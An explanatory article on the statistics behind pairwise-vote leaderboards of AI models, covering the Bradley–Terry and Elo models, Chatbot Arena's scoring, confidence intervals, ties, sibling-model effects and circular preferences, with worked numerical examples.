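# Statistical pitfalls in pairwise-preference rankings of AI persuasiveness and quality

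## How votes between two answers become a ranking

A pairwise-preference ranking orders competitors using many votes, or pairwise comparisons, each a choice between two of them. AI companies, researchers and journalists use these rankings to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A judge sees two answers to the same question, or follows two sides of a debate, and picks the better or more persuasive one. A statistical procedure then turns the votes into one score per model and ranks the models by score.

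Pairwise rankings ask judges to choose between two answers, rather than mark each out of ten, mostly because people mark differently. One person may give a seven to an answer that another would give a nine, and *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is hard to hold a large crowd to one grading standard. Almost anyone can pick the better of two answers without instructions.

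### Where the votes come from

The best-known source of these votes is an arena, a website that ranks AI models from visitors' votes on answers to their own questions. Chatbot Arena began in April 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later took the name LMArena, and is now a company called Arena. A visitor types any question, and two unnamed AI models answer side by side. The visitor can keep chatting with both until one seems better, then votes for one of them or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. The organisers throw out conversations in which a model or its maker has been named, since the vote would no longer be blind. Visitors can also compare two named models of their choice, but according to Arena's *FAQ* those votes do not count towards the public ranking.

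Arena chooses pairs of models using a rule, described by Chiang and colleagues, that favours the pair whose uncertainty would fall most with one more vote. Closely matched models are therefore compared more often than obviously mismatched ones.

A second source uses a language model as judge instead of the crowd, and a fixed list of questions instead of the open question box. In *Chatbot Arena*, the post that launched the site, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) compared the new arena with an evaluation from their earlier work on a chatbot called Vicuna, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 both wrote the questions and judged the answers. This kind of test is cheap, and anyone can rerun it on the same questions. Arena combined the two approaches in July 2026, when it introduced automatic scores, named AutoEval, to rate new AI models while human votes come in.

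Debate tournaments produce a third kind of vote. Researchers assign two AI models opposite answers to defend, let them argue for a few rounds, and have a judge (a person or another language model) pick the winner. Each model debates several others, which produces a record of wins and losses like that of a chess tournament. Researchers often know which answer is correct, so they can check whether the winners defended it.

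The arithmetic that follows is the same for all three sources. Each vote becomes one line of data containing only the two competitors and the winner, without the question, the judge's reasons or the margin of victory.

### The Bradley–Terry model

One way to summarize such data is by win rate, the share of comparisons a competitor wins against a stated set of opponents. Win rates are misleading when competitors face different opponents. An AI model that wins 70% of its votes against last year's chatbots may well be weaker than one that wins half its votes against this year's best. On a big arena, the opponents always differ. The Text board of Arena (2026), which covers everyday chat, listed 427 AI models on 22 November 2026, or 90,951 possible pairs. Spread evenly, the board's 9,241,799 votes would give each pair about 100. But many of the old models had left the site before the new ones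 arrived, so voters could not compare them directly.

The Bradley–Terry model gets around this by giving each competitor a single score, written s, and tying the chance of a win to the difference between two scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

With equal scores, the chance of winning is 50%. A lead of one unit raises it to 73%, and a lead of two units to 88%. In this formula, the logarithm of the odds of winning (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) equals the gap in scores. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also gives an older form that some readers will find easier. Each competitor has a positive "strength", which is the exponential of its score, and its chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. A competitor with strength 3 therefore has a 75% chance of beating one with strength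 1.

The formula uses only the gap between two scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give the first competitor the same 73% chance of winning as scores of 102 and 101, so votes cannot determine where zero lies on the scale. Whoever fits the scores has to choose the zero point arbitrarily, either by making all the scores add up to zero or by setting one competitor's score to zero, as Chiang and colleagues do. A published score of 1,500 therefore means nothing by itself. If every AI model on a board improved by the same amount, the gaps between them would not change. Readers also cannot compare scores from different boards, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 warns in its weekly digest of Arena results, *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

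### Finding the scores

The standard way to find the scores is maximum likelihood. For any trial set of scores, the formula gives a probability for each recorded vote. If A had a 60% chance of beating B, the vote gets 0.6 if A won and 0.4 if B won. The product of these numbers over all the votes, called the likelihood, is the probability of the whole voting record if the trial scores were the true ones. The best scores are those that make the likelihood as large as possible. This calculation is a logistic regression, the usual method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and ordinary software does it quickly.

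The scores fit the votes best when each competitor's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, which can be shown with a little calculus. This test is enough to fit a small example by hand.

Suppose three AI models meet, with 100 votes on each pair. A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 60 to 40, and A beats C by 75 to 25. Model A has 135 wins in all, B has 100 and C has 65. Set B's score at zero. The record is symmetrical around B, so A must sit as far above zero as C sits below it, and only that one distance, x, remains to be found. A's predicted wins are 100 times the chance that goes with a gap of x (against B) plus 100 times the chance that goes with a gap of 2x (against C). Trial and error does the rest:

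| Trial x | Predicted wins, A over B | Predicted wins, A over C | A's total (target 135) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 57.4 | 64.6 | 122.0 |
| 0.70 | 66.8 | 80.2 | 147.0 |
| 0.45 | 61.1 | 71.1 | 132.2 |
| 0.52 | 62.7 | 73.9 | 136.6 |
| 0.494 | 62.1 | 72.9 | 135.0 |

So A scores 0.494, B scores 0 and C scores −0.494. These scores reproduce each answer's total wins, but not exactly the result for each pair. The formula predicts 62 wins for A over B where the votes gave 60, and 73 for A over C where they gave 75, because it has only two score gaps with which to fit three results. This constraint gets much tighter as the board grows. Fang and colleagues note that n competitors have n(n−1)/2 pairwise win probabilities, while the Bradley–Terry model has only n−1 free numbers. On Arena's Text board, 426 numbers have to represent 90,951 probabilities.

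Giving each competitor a single score makes it possible to compare competitors that never met. If the example had no votes between A and C, the formula would multiply A's odds against B (1.5) by B's odds against C (1.5). This gives A odds of 2.25 against C, or a 69% chance of winning. A common scale exists only if some chain of shared opponents links every competitor to every other.

Some pairs come up far more often than others, so in Arena's own fit Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of the probability of drawing its pair. This keeps the most common pairs from dominating the result. In the long run, the weights change the result only to the extent that the formula doesn't hold exactly.

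### The Elo scale

Most leaderboards convert scores like 0.494 to the scale used for chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. One unit of log-odds then equals 400 divided by ln 10, or about 174 points. In the example, model A leads B by 86 points, and with B set at 1,000, the three ratings are 1,086, 1,000 and 914.

| Lead in points | Lead in log-odds | Chance that the leader wins |
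|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.058 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 0.288 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 0.576 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 1.151 | 76.0% |

(Where a ranking counts a tie as half a win for each side, as Chatbot Arena did when it adopted the Bradley–Terry model, read the last column as wins plus half of the ties.)

Most people would overestimate these percentages from a league table. Two Google models led the November 2026 Text board, Gemini 4 Carbon with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. That seven-point lead gives Carbon a 51% chance of winning a vote against Argon. Carbon led the fifteenth model by 34 points, which gives it a 55% chance. Arena can also adjust its scores for features of style, such as the length of an answer. An adjusted gap gives the chance of winning when the two answers are similar in style.

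### From chess to chatbots

The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced the formula in 1929 to rate players in chess tournaments, and called the scores *Spielstärken* (playing strengths). Two years earlier, the American psychologist Louis Thurstone had published a similar model of human judgments, in which each item makes a noisy impression on the judge, who picks the item with the stronger impression. Thurstone assumed the noise was normally distributed, which gives almost the same win probabilities as Zermelo's formula. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry developed Zermelo's version into a method for paired-comparison experiments, now known as the Bradley-Terry model.

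Arpad Elo, a physicist and strong chess player, had a more practical problem. Chess federations needed ratings that anyone could bring up to date with pencil and paper after a game. Elo's rule does this:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and one half for a draw. The expected result is the win probability that the two current ratings imply, and K is a constant that sets how far one game can move a rating. If K is 32, a player who is 200 points ahead has a 76% chance of winning, so a win adds only about 8 points to their rating, while a loss subtracts about 24.

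Chatbot Arena launched with this system, but it was a poor match because the ratings depend on the order of the games. Suppose A and B both start at 1,000, with K = 32, and each wins one game. If A wins first, A ends on 998.5 and B on 1,001.5. If B wins first, the ratings are reversed, so whoever won last ranks higher. A smaller K reduces this effect, but it also means a strong newcomer takes longer to reach a high rating. And because K stays fixed, the ratings keep fluctuating however many votes arrive.

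Elo's running update is reasonable for chess, because players improve and decline, so recent games should count for more, and because for most of the system's history nobody had every game in one place. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December post by LMSYS, the research group then running the site, explains why neither reason applies to its rankings. LMSYS had the complete voting history, and most AI models stay the same after release, so an old vote is as good as a new one, although a company can quietly change a model it hosts itself. LMSYS had first tried to steady the ratings by shuffling the votes into 1,000 random orders and recomputing the Elo scores each time. This worked, but it made the 95% confidence intervals too wide (a 95% confidence interval is a range built to contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples). So the group dropped the running update and fitted the Bradley–Terry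 model to all the votes at once. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, by Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, describes Bradley–Terry and Elo as the batch and online forms of closely related models.

LMSYS found that the two methods gave very similar average ratings and almost the same rankings. The main improvement was in the confidence intervals, which were now wide for new models with few votes and narrow for established ones.

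IT之家 was still calling Arena's numbers ELO scores in September 2026. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) explains in a footnote that these are Bradley–Terry scores rescaled to the Elo range. Many other "Elo" leaderboards of AI models also report rescaled Bradley–Terry scores. LMArena has since published the code behind its leaderboards, which fits a Bradley–Terry model and calculates the intervals directly from a formula.

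Arena's first leaderboard, in May 2023, ranked nine AI models on 4,700 votes. By January 2024 the site had more than 50 models and about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people, and 77% of the conversations were in English. The 9.2 million votes of November 2026 come from the Text board alone. Across all its boards, which also cover images, video, web search and programming, Arena had passed 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors by June 2026, according to its chief executive, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reported that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October. Arena earns part of its income by selling detailed evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks. Fleisig and colleagues observe that rankings from Arena and other prominent sites of this type, such as Artificial Analysis and DesignArena, now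 affect which AI models people use, which companies get funding and how much developers earn.

### Fit, precision and meaning

With this much resting on a single column of numbers, it helps to keep apart three questions that people often run together.

Anyone with the data can check whether the Bradley–Terry model fits the votes by comparing the predicted win rate for each pair with the observed one. In the small example, the two differed by about two percentage points. Zheng and colleagues made this comparison for their first nine models and thought the predictions matched the observed rates relatively well. But the fit can be poor. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 70 votes to 30, the best-fitting scores are all equal, so the model predicts a 50% win rate in every pair, although the winner of each pair got 70% of the votes.

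A score's precision depends on how many votes there are and how they were gathered, and the confidence interval is supposed to express it. In the first week of September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Arena's overall table with 1,507 points, plus or minus 5, on 27,189 votes. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,505, plus or minus 4, on 72,099. The intervals mostly overlap, so the data don't show which model should rank first. For this reason, Arena now prints a "rank spread" next to each rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. For Claude Opus 4.6 that week, it was first place.

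A narrow confidence interval is not evidence that the Bradley–Terry formula fits the votes. Chiang and colleagues sensibly chose a type of interval that stays valid in large samples even when the formula is false, but it is then an interval for the best-fitting score, which may still predict the votes poorly. In the circular case above, a million more votes would pin down the three-way tie to a fraction of a point, but every prediction would still be wrong by 20 percentage points.

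The remaining question is whether the score measures the quality it is named after, which researchers call construct validity. Good answers to the other two questions don't establish this. If a judge favoured the longer answer, and did so more strongly the bigger the difference in length, the votes could fit the formula well and the intervals would narrow as more votes came in, but the result would rank AI models by the length of their answers. IT之家 says that Arena's table reflects users' subjective preferences and is not a test of absolute ability. In July 2026, Arena added a version of its ranking that takes factual accuracy into account alongside preference.

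When LMSYS switched to the Bradley–Terry model in 2023, it stopped pooling votes for the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, because the model requires competitors that stay the same. The older version scored 1,201, 49 points above the newer one's 1,152. LMSYS offered three possible explanations. The site's users or their questions might have changed over the summer. The comparison might have been unfair because the older version had never faced the models that joined after its retirement. Or people might really have preferred the older version. LMSYS put it back online, partly to match it directly against its successor, and after 1,000 new votes its results were holding up. That made the third explanation more likely, but it didn't show what people had liked about the older version's answers or whether those answers were any better.

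## What the Bradley–Terry and Elo models assume

The Bradley–Terry formula, in which the log-odds of a win equal the gap between two scores, is true only under certain conditions, and the software that fits the scores doesn't check them. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, list three: votes that fairly represent each AI model, transitive results (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), and a chain of matchups that links every AI model to every other. A fuller list looks like this:

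| Assumption | What goes wrong if it is false |
|---|---|
| Each AI model has one fixed score | The score blends different versions or periods and may describe none of them |
| Log-odds add along a chain: A's lead over C is A's lead over B plus B's lead over C | Predictions for pairs that seldom met are wrong, and ranks can depend on who met whom |
| Votes are independent of each other | Confidence intervals come out too narrow |
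| The question and the particular opponent have no effect beyond the scores | The ranking changes with the mix of questions and opponents |
| A tie means that two AI models are equal | Ties pull together scores that should be further apart |

Elo ratings use the same formula and need the same conditions, except that they let a competitor's strength change over time.

The assumption that a model's score is fixed holds up rather well. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of AI models whose versions never changed. Within a pair, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024 (an estimated 0.00 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.13).

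Differences between questions can make the Bradley–Terry model fail overall even when it holds for each type of question. Suppose half the questions are so easy that voters choose at random, while on the other half A leads B by two units on the log-odds scale and B leads C by the same amount. Over all questions, A beats B 69% of the time, as does B against C. Multiplying the odds from these two results, the model predicts that A beats C 83% of the time, but the true figure is 74%. Statisticians can fit separate scores for hidden groups of questions or voters, although Fang and colleagues warn that these mixture models are very hard to analyse.

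### Why expected wins equal observed wins

The condition used earlier to fit a small example by hand, that each competitor's expected wins equal its actual wins, follows from the likelihood. Let m_ij be the number of votes on the pair i and j, and w_ij the number that i won. It is easier to work with the logarithm of the likelihood, which peaks at the same scores. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, write it in this form:

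log-likelihood = sum over pairs of [ w_ij (s_i − s_j) − m_ij ln(1 + exp(s_i − s_j)) ]

At the peak, a tiny change in any one score makes no difference, so the slope with respect to each s_i is zero. The first term contributes i's wins over j to this slope. The second subtracts m_ij × exp(s_i − s_j) / (1 + exp(s_i − s_j)), and that fraction is just the Bradley–Terry probability that i beats j. Setting the slope to zero gives, for every competitor i:

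sum over j of w_ij = sum over j of m_ij × P(i beats j)

The log-likelihood has only one peak, so scores that satisfy all these equations maximize it. Sometimes no finite scores satisfy them. For example, an AI model that has won every vote would need an infinitely high score to fit its record. Han and colleagues cite Ford's 1957 proof that finite scores exist only if every way of dividing the competitors into two groups leaves each group with at least one win over the other.

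The fitting condition also implies that, given the list of who met whom, the scores depend only on each competitor's total wins. In the earlier example with 100 votes per pair, A beat B by 60 to 40, B beat C by 60 to 40, and A beat C by 75 to 25. Suppose instead that A beat B by 75 to 25, B beat C by 75 to 25, and A beat C by only 60 to 40. The totals are still 135, 100 and 65, so the scores remain 0.494, 0 and −0.494. But A now does worse against C, the weakest competitor, than against B, and no set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce that pattern.

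### How the schedule can reverse a ranking

When the formula is wrong, the fit still returns scores, but they depend on the schedule. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, show how bad this can get. They invent five players whose true order is clear: each player beats everyone below it more often than not, and a higher-placed player always does at least as well as a lower-placed one against any given opponent. Player 2, for instance, beats player 3 in 60% of their games. But only four of the ten possible pairs ever meet, all equally often:

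| Pair that meets | Chance that the first player wins |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 99% |
| 2 and 4 | 70% |
| 4 and 5 | 51% |
| 3 and 5 | 99% |

With unlimited games, the fitted scores for players 1 to 5 are 5.48, 0.89, 4.60, 0.04 and 0. These scores imply that player 3 has a 98% chance of beating player 2, when it would actually lose 60% of the time. Player 3 scores so high because it only plays player 5, the weakest, and beats it almost every time. Player 2 would also beat player 5 in 99% of games, but they never meet, so player 2's score relative to player 5 depends on results involving player 4. With 10,000 simulated games, the intervals for players 2 and 3 don't come close to overlapping, so a reader would take the wrong order as settled.

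The mistake disappears if all ten pairs meet equally often. Tang, Wang and Jin prove that the Bradley–Terry ranking is then the same as ranking by average win rate (the Borda count). The five averages are 99%, 57.5%, 50%, 30.5% and 13%, in the right order.

Real arenas fall somewhere in between. In Chatbot Arena's data, the ratings of the two AI models in a vote had a correlation of 0.37, so models tended to meet others of similar strength. Arena gives more weight to votes on rarely drawn pairs, which brings the fit closer to what an even schedule would give, but it can't supply results for pairs that never met.

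Even when the formula is right, the precision of the scores depends on which AI models are compared and how often. Han and colleagues compare the votes to an electrical network in which each pair is a wire that conducts better the more votes it has. The likely error in the gap between two models' scores depends mainly on the electrical resistance between them. If two models are connected only by a single chain of opponents with few votes, the gap between their scores is poorly measured, however many votes the rest of the leaderboard has.

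### Testing the fit

To test the Bradley–Terry formula, one can compare it with a model that assumes nothing and gives every pair its own win rate, equal to the share observed. The free model always fits at least as well, since it has more numbers to adjust. The test asks whether it fits better by more than chance would explain. The usual measure is twice the difference in log-likelihood:

G² = 2 × sum of [ observed wins × ln(observed wins / expected wins) ]

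The sum includes both members of each pair. If the formula holds and each pair has many votes, G² follows a chi-square distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of pairs compared, minus the number of competitors, plus one. With three AI models, there is one degree of freedom, and G² exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

| Record (100 votes per pair) | A's wins over B | B's wins over C | A's wins over C | G² |
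|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 | 60 | 75 | 0.6 |
| Same totals, rearranged | 75 | 75 | 60 | 22.7 |
| Circle | 70 | 70 | 30 | 49.4 |

The first two records have identical scores, but only the first passes the test.

A failed test doesn't show how much the misfit matters. If the original example had 10,000 votes per pair and the same percentages, G² would be 61 and the model would fail overwhelmingly, although its predictions would still be off by only about two percentage points. The model will probably fail the test in any arena with millions of votes.

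On a large leaderboard, many pairs have few votes or none, so the chi-square calculation fails. Tang, Wang and Jin therefore split the votes randomly into halves. They use one half to construct two extra predictors, then check whether these improve a Bradley–Terry fit to the other half. If the formula were true, the predictors would not improve the fit. The test rejected the formula on all eight datasets, which covered chess, Go, tennis and other games as well as 1.5 million Arena votes. Arena was one of the closer cases, passing with the standard predictors and failing only with a pair of predictors that can represent circular results.

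They also forecast each vote from the earlier ones and scored the forecasts with a loss, where lower is better and a 50/50 forecast gets 0.693. On Arena's votes, Elo and a system with several ratings per AI model both scored 0.661, and using each pair's own past win rate scored 0.662. The Bradley–Terry formula is false for Arena, but the more flexible alternatives predicted votes no better on average.

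### Near-copies

An average over all votes can hide a large error in a small group of pairs, and there is such a group. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, examined 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 AI models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They suspected that voters separate closely related models more sharply than the scores imply, so they added a multiplier, k, to the formula:

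log-odds that i beats j = k × (s_i − s_j)

Unrelated pairs have k = 1. Related pairs get their own k, which the researchers fit together with the scores. They sorted every pair by its family ties before using any votes, because votes alone can't show which pairs need a k other than 1. If each pair could have its own k, the model could fit almost any set of votes.

| Relation | Pairs | k, 2024 data (95% interval) | k, 2025 data |
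|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one AI model | 17 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 49 | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.15 |
| Other pairs from the same lab | 119 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.17 |

(The pair counts are for the 2024 data, and both columns leave out ties.)

A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. Based on their results against the same other opponents, Meta's Llama 3 70B should beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 60.3% of their direct matchups, which corresponds to an Elo lead of 73 points. It won 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, which corresponds to a lead of 105.

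The effect remained when the researchers kept only English questions, only coding questions, or only pairs with at least 200 votes. An AI model is often compared with its predecessor just after launch, so they also gave every model a separate score for each week. The three multipliers barely changed (1.36, 1.23 and 1.13). Unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a k of 0.99, so timing isn't the explanation. Comparing head-to-head results directly with results against shared opponents, without fitting any scores, gave a similar result.

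Counting a tie as half a win for each side, as Arena does, lowers the multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. The 2025 dataset is also small, at 135,634 votes. Its three multipliers, taken together, clearly differ from 1, but each one is imprecise.

Choice theorists predicted this pattern long before chatbots. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is on offer. Applied to two options at a time, this principle, known as Luce's choice axiom, leads to the Bradley–Terry formula. A year later the economist Gérard Debreu objected with an example about recorded music. In a version for pairs, listeners compare three recordings two at a time: two of the same symphony, one slightly better than the other, and one of a string quartet. Suppose that listeners split evenly between the quartet and either symphony recording, because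 the choice is a matter of taste. The formula must then give all three recordings the same score, so it predicts an even split between the two symphony recordings. But those two differ only in small details, so most listeners would pick the better one.

Thurstone's older model of noisy impressions shows how this could happen. If the noise in a judge's impressions of two answers has standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, then

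P(i beats j) = Φ( (s_i − s_j) / (σ √(2(1 − ρ))) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Noise that affects both answers equally cancels out. The more two answers share, the higher ρ is and the less noise is left to hide the true gap. If unrelated models have a correlation of zero, a k of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between versions of the same model.

This explanation fits the data, but Bakshi and colleagues can't confirm that it is the cause. Voters might instead differ in their taste for features that models in the same family share. Similar wording is associated with a higher k. After accounting for wording, the family labels added little in the 2025 data but still helped in the 2024 data.

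Arena never shows three answers at once, so its votes can't test Luce's axiom itself. The researchers tested it using four language models as judges. When one of three answers was a near-copy of another, it took votes mostly from the answer it resembled, raising the odds of the third answer over that one by about 10%. Within a single question, the average shift was smaller and could have been zero, so part of the effect may come from similar answers doing well and badly on the same questions.

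Giving each relation its own k and its own tendency to tie barely changed the leaderboard. It moved the average AI model by 2.2 Elo points and none by more than 8. No siblings swapped places, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. The correction made more difference to the odds between siblings. On held-out votes, plain scores put those log-odds about 9% too close to even, and the correction roughly halved the error. But when the researchers applied a correction learned on the 2024 votes to newer AI models, the improvement in those odds was too small to establish.

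Direct votes are a better remedy. In the researchers' simulations, about 260 head-to-head votes measured the win rate between two sibling models to within 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points, no matter how many votes were collected. A lab that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one should compare the two directly rather than subtract their leaderboard scores.

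### What a tie means

The basic Bradley–Terry formula has no room for ties. Arena's half-win rule gets around this, and in 1970 the statistician Roger Davidson proposed a more careful solution. Write d for the gap s_i − s_j and ν for a number that sets how common ties are:

P(i wins) = exp(d/2) / [exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + ν]

P(tie) = ν / [exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + ν]

The odds of a win against a loss are still exp(d), so the decisive votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula. If equal AI models tie 35% of the time, ν is about 1.08. A model that leads by one unit, or 174 Elo points, then wins 49.5% of votes, loses 18.2% and ties 32.3%. Under the half-win rule, its win rate is 65.6%, which corresponds to a lead of only 112 points. The rule compresses the scale, though in a case like this it doesn't change the ranking.

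An older model by Rao and Kupper assumes instead that judges call a tie whenever the difference they perceive is below a threshold. When *Polyrating* (2024) compared four ways of modelling Arena's votes, Rao and Kupper's predicted worst, although the comparison is awkward because only some of the four predict ties.

Both models use one tie setting for every pair. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) relaxed this assumption in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, using 1.37 million Arena comparisons, of which 20.4% were ties. They gave each pair its own tendency to tie, calculated from a few numbers per AI model to avoid fitting thousands of separate ones. They also let the noise in judges' impressions be correlated between models, as in Thurstone's formula. The fit improved, while the top ranks stayed much the same. The correlations could in principle capture the sibling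 effect, but the similarities between models have to be estimated from votes alone. When Bakshi and colleagues tested the method on votes held back from the fit, it gained very little until they added the family labels.

All of these models still treat a tie as a sign that two competitors are close. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggested that ties depend more on the question than on how close the competitors are, because both answers to an easy question will be good. They had GPT-4.1 rate the questions from 3,000 Arena votes for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two AI models' ratings made almost no difference. Ties became less likely only in the tenth of votes with the widest gaps, by 4% to 11%.

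The same researchers went through three sets of Arena votes in order, predicting each result (ties included) before updating the ratings. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were ties. When they stopped updating after ties, accuracy rose by a relative 3.0% for Elo and 1.1% for an online version of Bradley–Terry. Skipping updates after the same number of randomly chosen votes didn't help. The gains are small, but if ties were good evidence that two models are equally good, skipping those updates should have made the predictions worse.

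Similar answers produce ties too. Bakshi and colleagues found ties in 44% of votes between versions of the same model and 35% of votes between unrelated models, counting "both are bad" votes as ties. Closeness in score explained little of the difference. When voters do pick a winner, they separate versions of the same model more sharply than unrelated models.

"Both are bad" votes raise a further problem because they judge the answers against the voter's own standard rather than against each other. Chen and colleagues found that the share of these votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same unchanged pairs, while the share of ordinary ties stayed level. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Under the half-win rule, this rise alone brings scores closer together. If we ignore ordinary ties, the lead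 of an AI model that wins 70% of decisive votes in both years would fall from 122 Elo points to 110, although neither model has changed.

### Match order and K in Elo

Suppose A and B start level and play ten games, of which A wins six. A Bradley–Terry fit gives A a lead of 70 points, whatever the order of the games. A's final lead under Elo depends on the order and on K, the constant that sets how far one game can move a rating:

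| Order of A's results | A's lead with K = 32 | A's lead with K = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Six wins, then four losses | −6 | +7 |
| Four losses, then six wins | +90 | +9 |

With Elo's K-factor at 32, A can win most of the games and still end with the lower rating because of the order in which the games were played. Order hardly matters when K is 4, but after ten games the ratings have moved only about a tenth of the way to their correct values.

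Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, studied this on a larger scale. They simulated 1,000 games between two AI models, shuffled the same results into different orders, and tried values of K from 1 to 64. When the better model won at least 60% of the time, the ratings were stable. When it won about half, a single order often ranked the worse model first, especially with a high K. Averaging over at least 100 orders mostly solved the problem. With human votes on real AI models, ratings were likewise stable for a pair that split 64 to 36, but unstable for a pair that split 51 to 49 until the researchers averaged over many orders.

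Averaging over game orders doesn't help if K is too small. In one simulation, A beat B 51% of the time, B beat C 75% of the time, and A never met C. With K at 1, the average over 100 orders put B 20 points above A, with standard errors below one point. B gained points from its games with C, while A could gain points only from its games with B, and gained them too slowly to catch up. With K at 16, the average put A 7 points ahead, which is what a 51% win rate implies. The error comes from the updating rule and not from any circularity in the simulated results, though Boubdir and colleagues call such errors failures of transitivity.

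Elo and Bradley–Terry are closely related. An Elo update is K times the difference between the actual and expected results, and that difference is the vote's contribution to the slope of the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood. Each update therefore moves the two ratings a small step towards a better fit for the latest vote. Tang, Wang and Jin use this to prove that if K shrinks at the right rate, Elo's average prediction loss approaches that of the best fixed set of Bradley–Terry scores, even when the Bradley–Terry formula is false. With enough votes, Elo reaches the same scores as the full fit, including any errors that come from the schedule.

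They also found that Elo and its close variants often predicted real games better than more flexible systems, mainly where each player had few games, because a system with more parameters needs more games to estimate them. This is a good reason to use simple ratings for chess players. *Polyrating* advises against using such running approximations for language models, because the approximations were designed for millions of players whose strength changes over time.

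## Circular preferences and voters who disagree

Bradley–Terry fits and Elo ratings cannot represent a circular preference, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because they give each AI model a single score, and scores can always be put in order. Even without a circle, disagreement among voters can produce a ranking that puts the majority's favourite second.

Statisticians describe how orderly a set of win rates is with two conditions. Weak stochastic transitivity only rules out circles: if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity also sets a minimum margin:

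P(A beats C) ≥ the larger of P(A beats B) and P(B beats C)

The Bradley–Terry model is stricter than either condition. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the weak condition allows A any win rate against C of at least 50%, and the strong condition any rate of at least 60%. Bradley–Terry requires a rate of about 69%.

If strong transitivity holds and A usually beats B, then A also does at least as well as B against every other opponent, so A's average win rate is at least as high. When all pairs meet equally often, the Bradley–Terry ranking follows average win rates, so it won't put B above A even if its predicted win percentages are wrong. When some pairs meet more often than others, it can. Tang, Wang and Jin invented five players who satisfied strong transitivity, and the Bradley–Terry fit still ranked two of them in the wrong order.

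### Where circles come from

Majority preferences can be circular even if every voter is consistent, as the French mathematician Condorcet noticed in 1785. Suppose a fifth of voters rank three AI models in the order A, B, C, another fifth rank them B, C, A, and another fifth C, A, B. The remaining two fifths vote at random. Two of the consistent groups, or 40% of voters, prefer A to B, and half of the random voters add another 20%, so A beats B with 60% of the vote. By the same arithmetic, B beats C and C beats A, each with 60%.

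A single judge can do the same thing when weighing several qualities. *TAME* (2026) gives an example with three answers scored on three qualities, which could be accuracy, clarity and completeness:

| Quality | Best answer | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A (0.9) | C (0.6) | B (0.3) |
| Clarity | B (0.9) | A (0.6) | C (0.3) |
| Completeness | C (0.9) | B (0.6) | A (0.3) |

A judge who picks whichever answer is better on two of the three qualities will choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. All three answers average 0.6.

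*Beyond Arrow* (2026) looked for circles of this kind in the results of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. It treated measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as the voters, and found that circles were widespread. However, its criterion was loose, because a subject counted as circular if any three of six measures produced a circle among any three AI models.

Position bias (a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where or when it appears) can also create circular preferences if A comes first when compared with B, B comes first when compared with C, and C comes first when compared with A.

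In debates, a style may work well only against particular opponents. In a hypothetical example, a debater who checks every claim might beat one who makes many quick claims, but lose to one who makes a single simple argument that leaves little to check. The simple arguer might in turn lose to the fast talker. Real cycles like this occur in games. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found the most circularity among game strategies of middling strength, and less among the very strong and the very weak.

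### A circle on an uneven schedule

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, and every pair is compared equally often, the three scores are equal, as in the earlier 70-to-30 circle.

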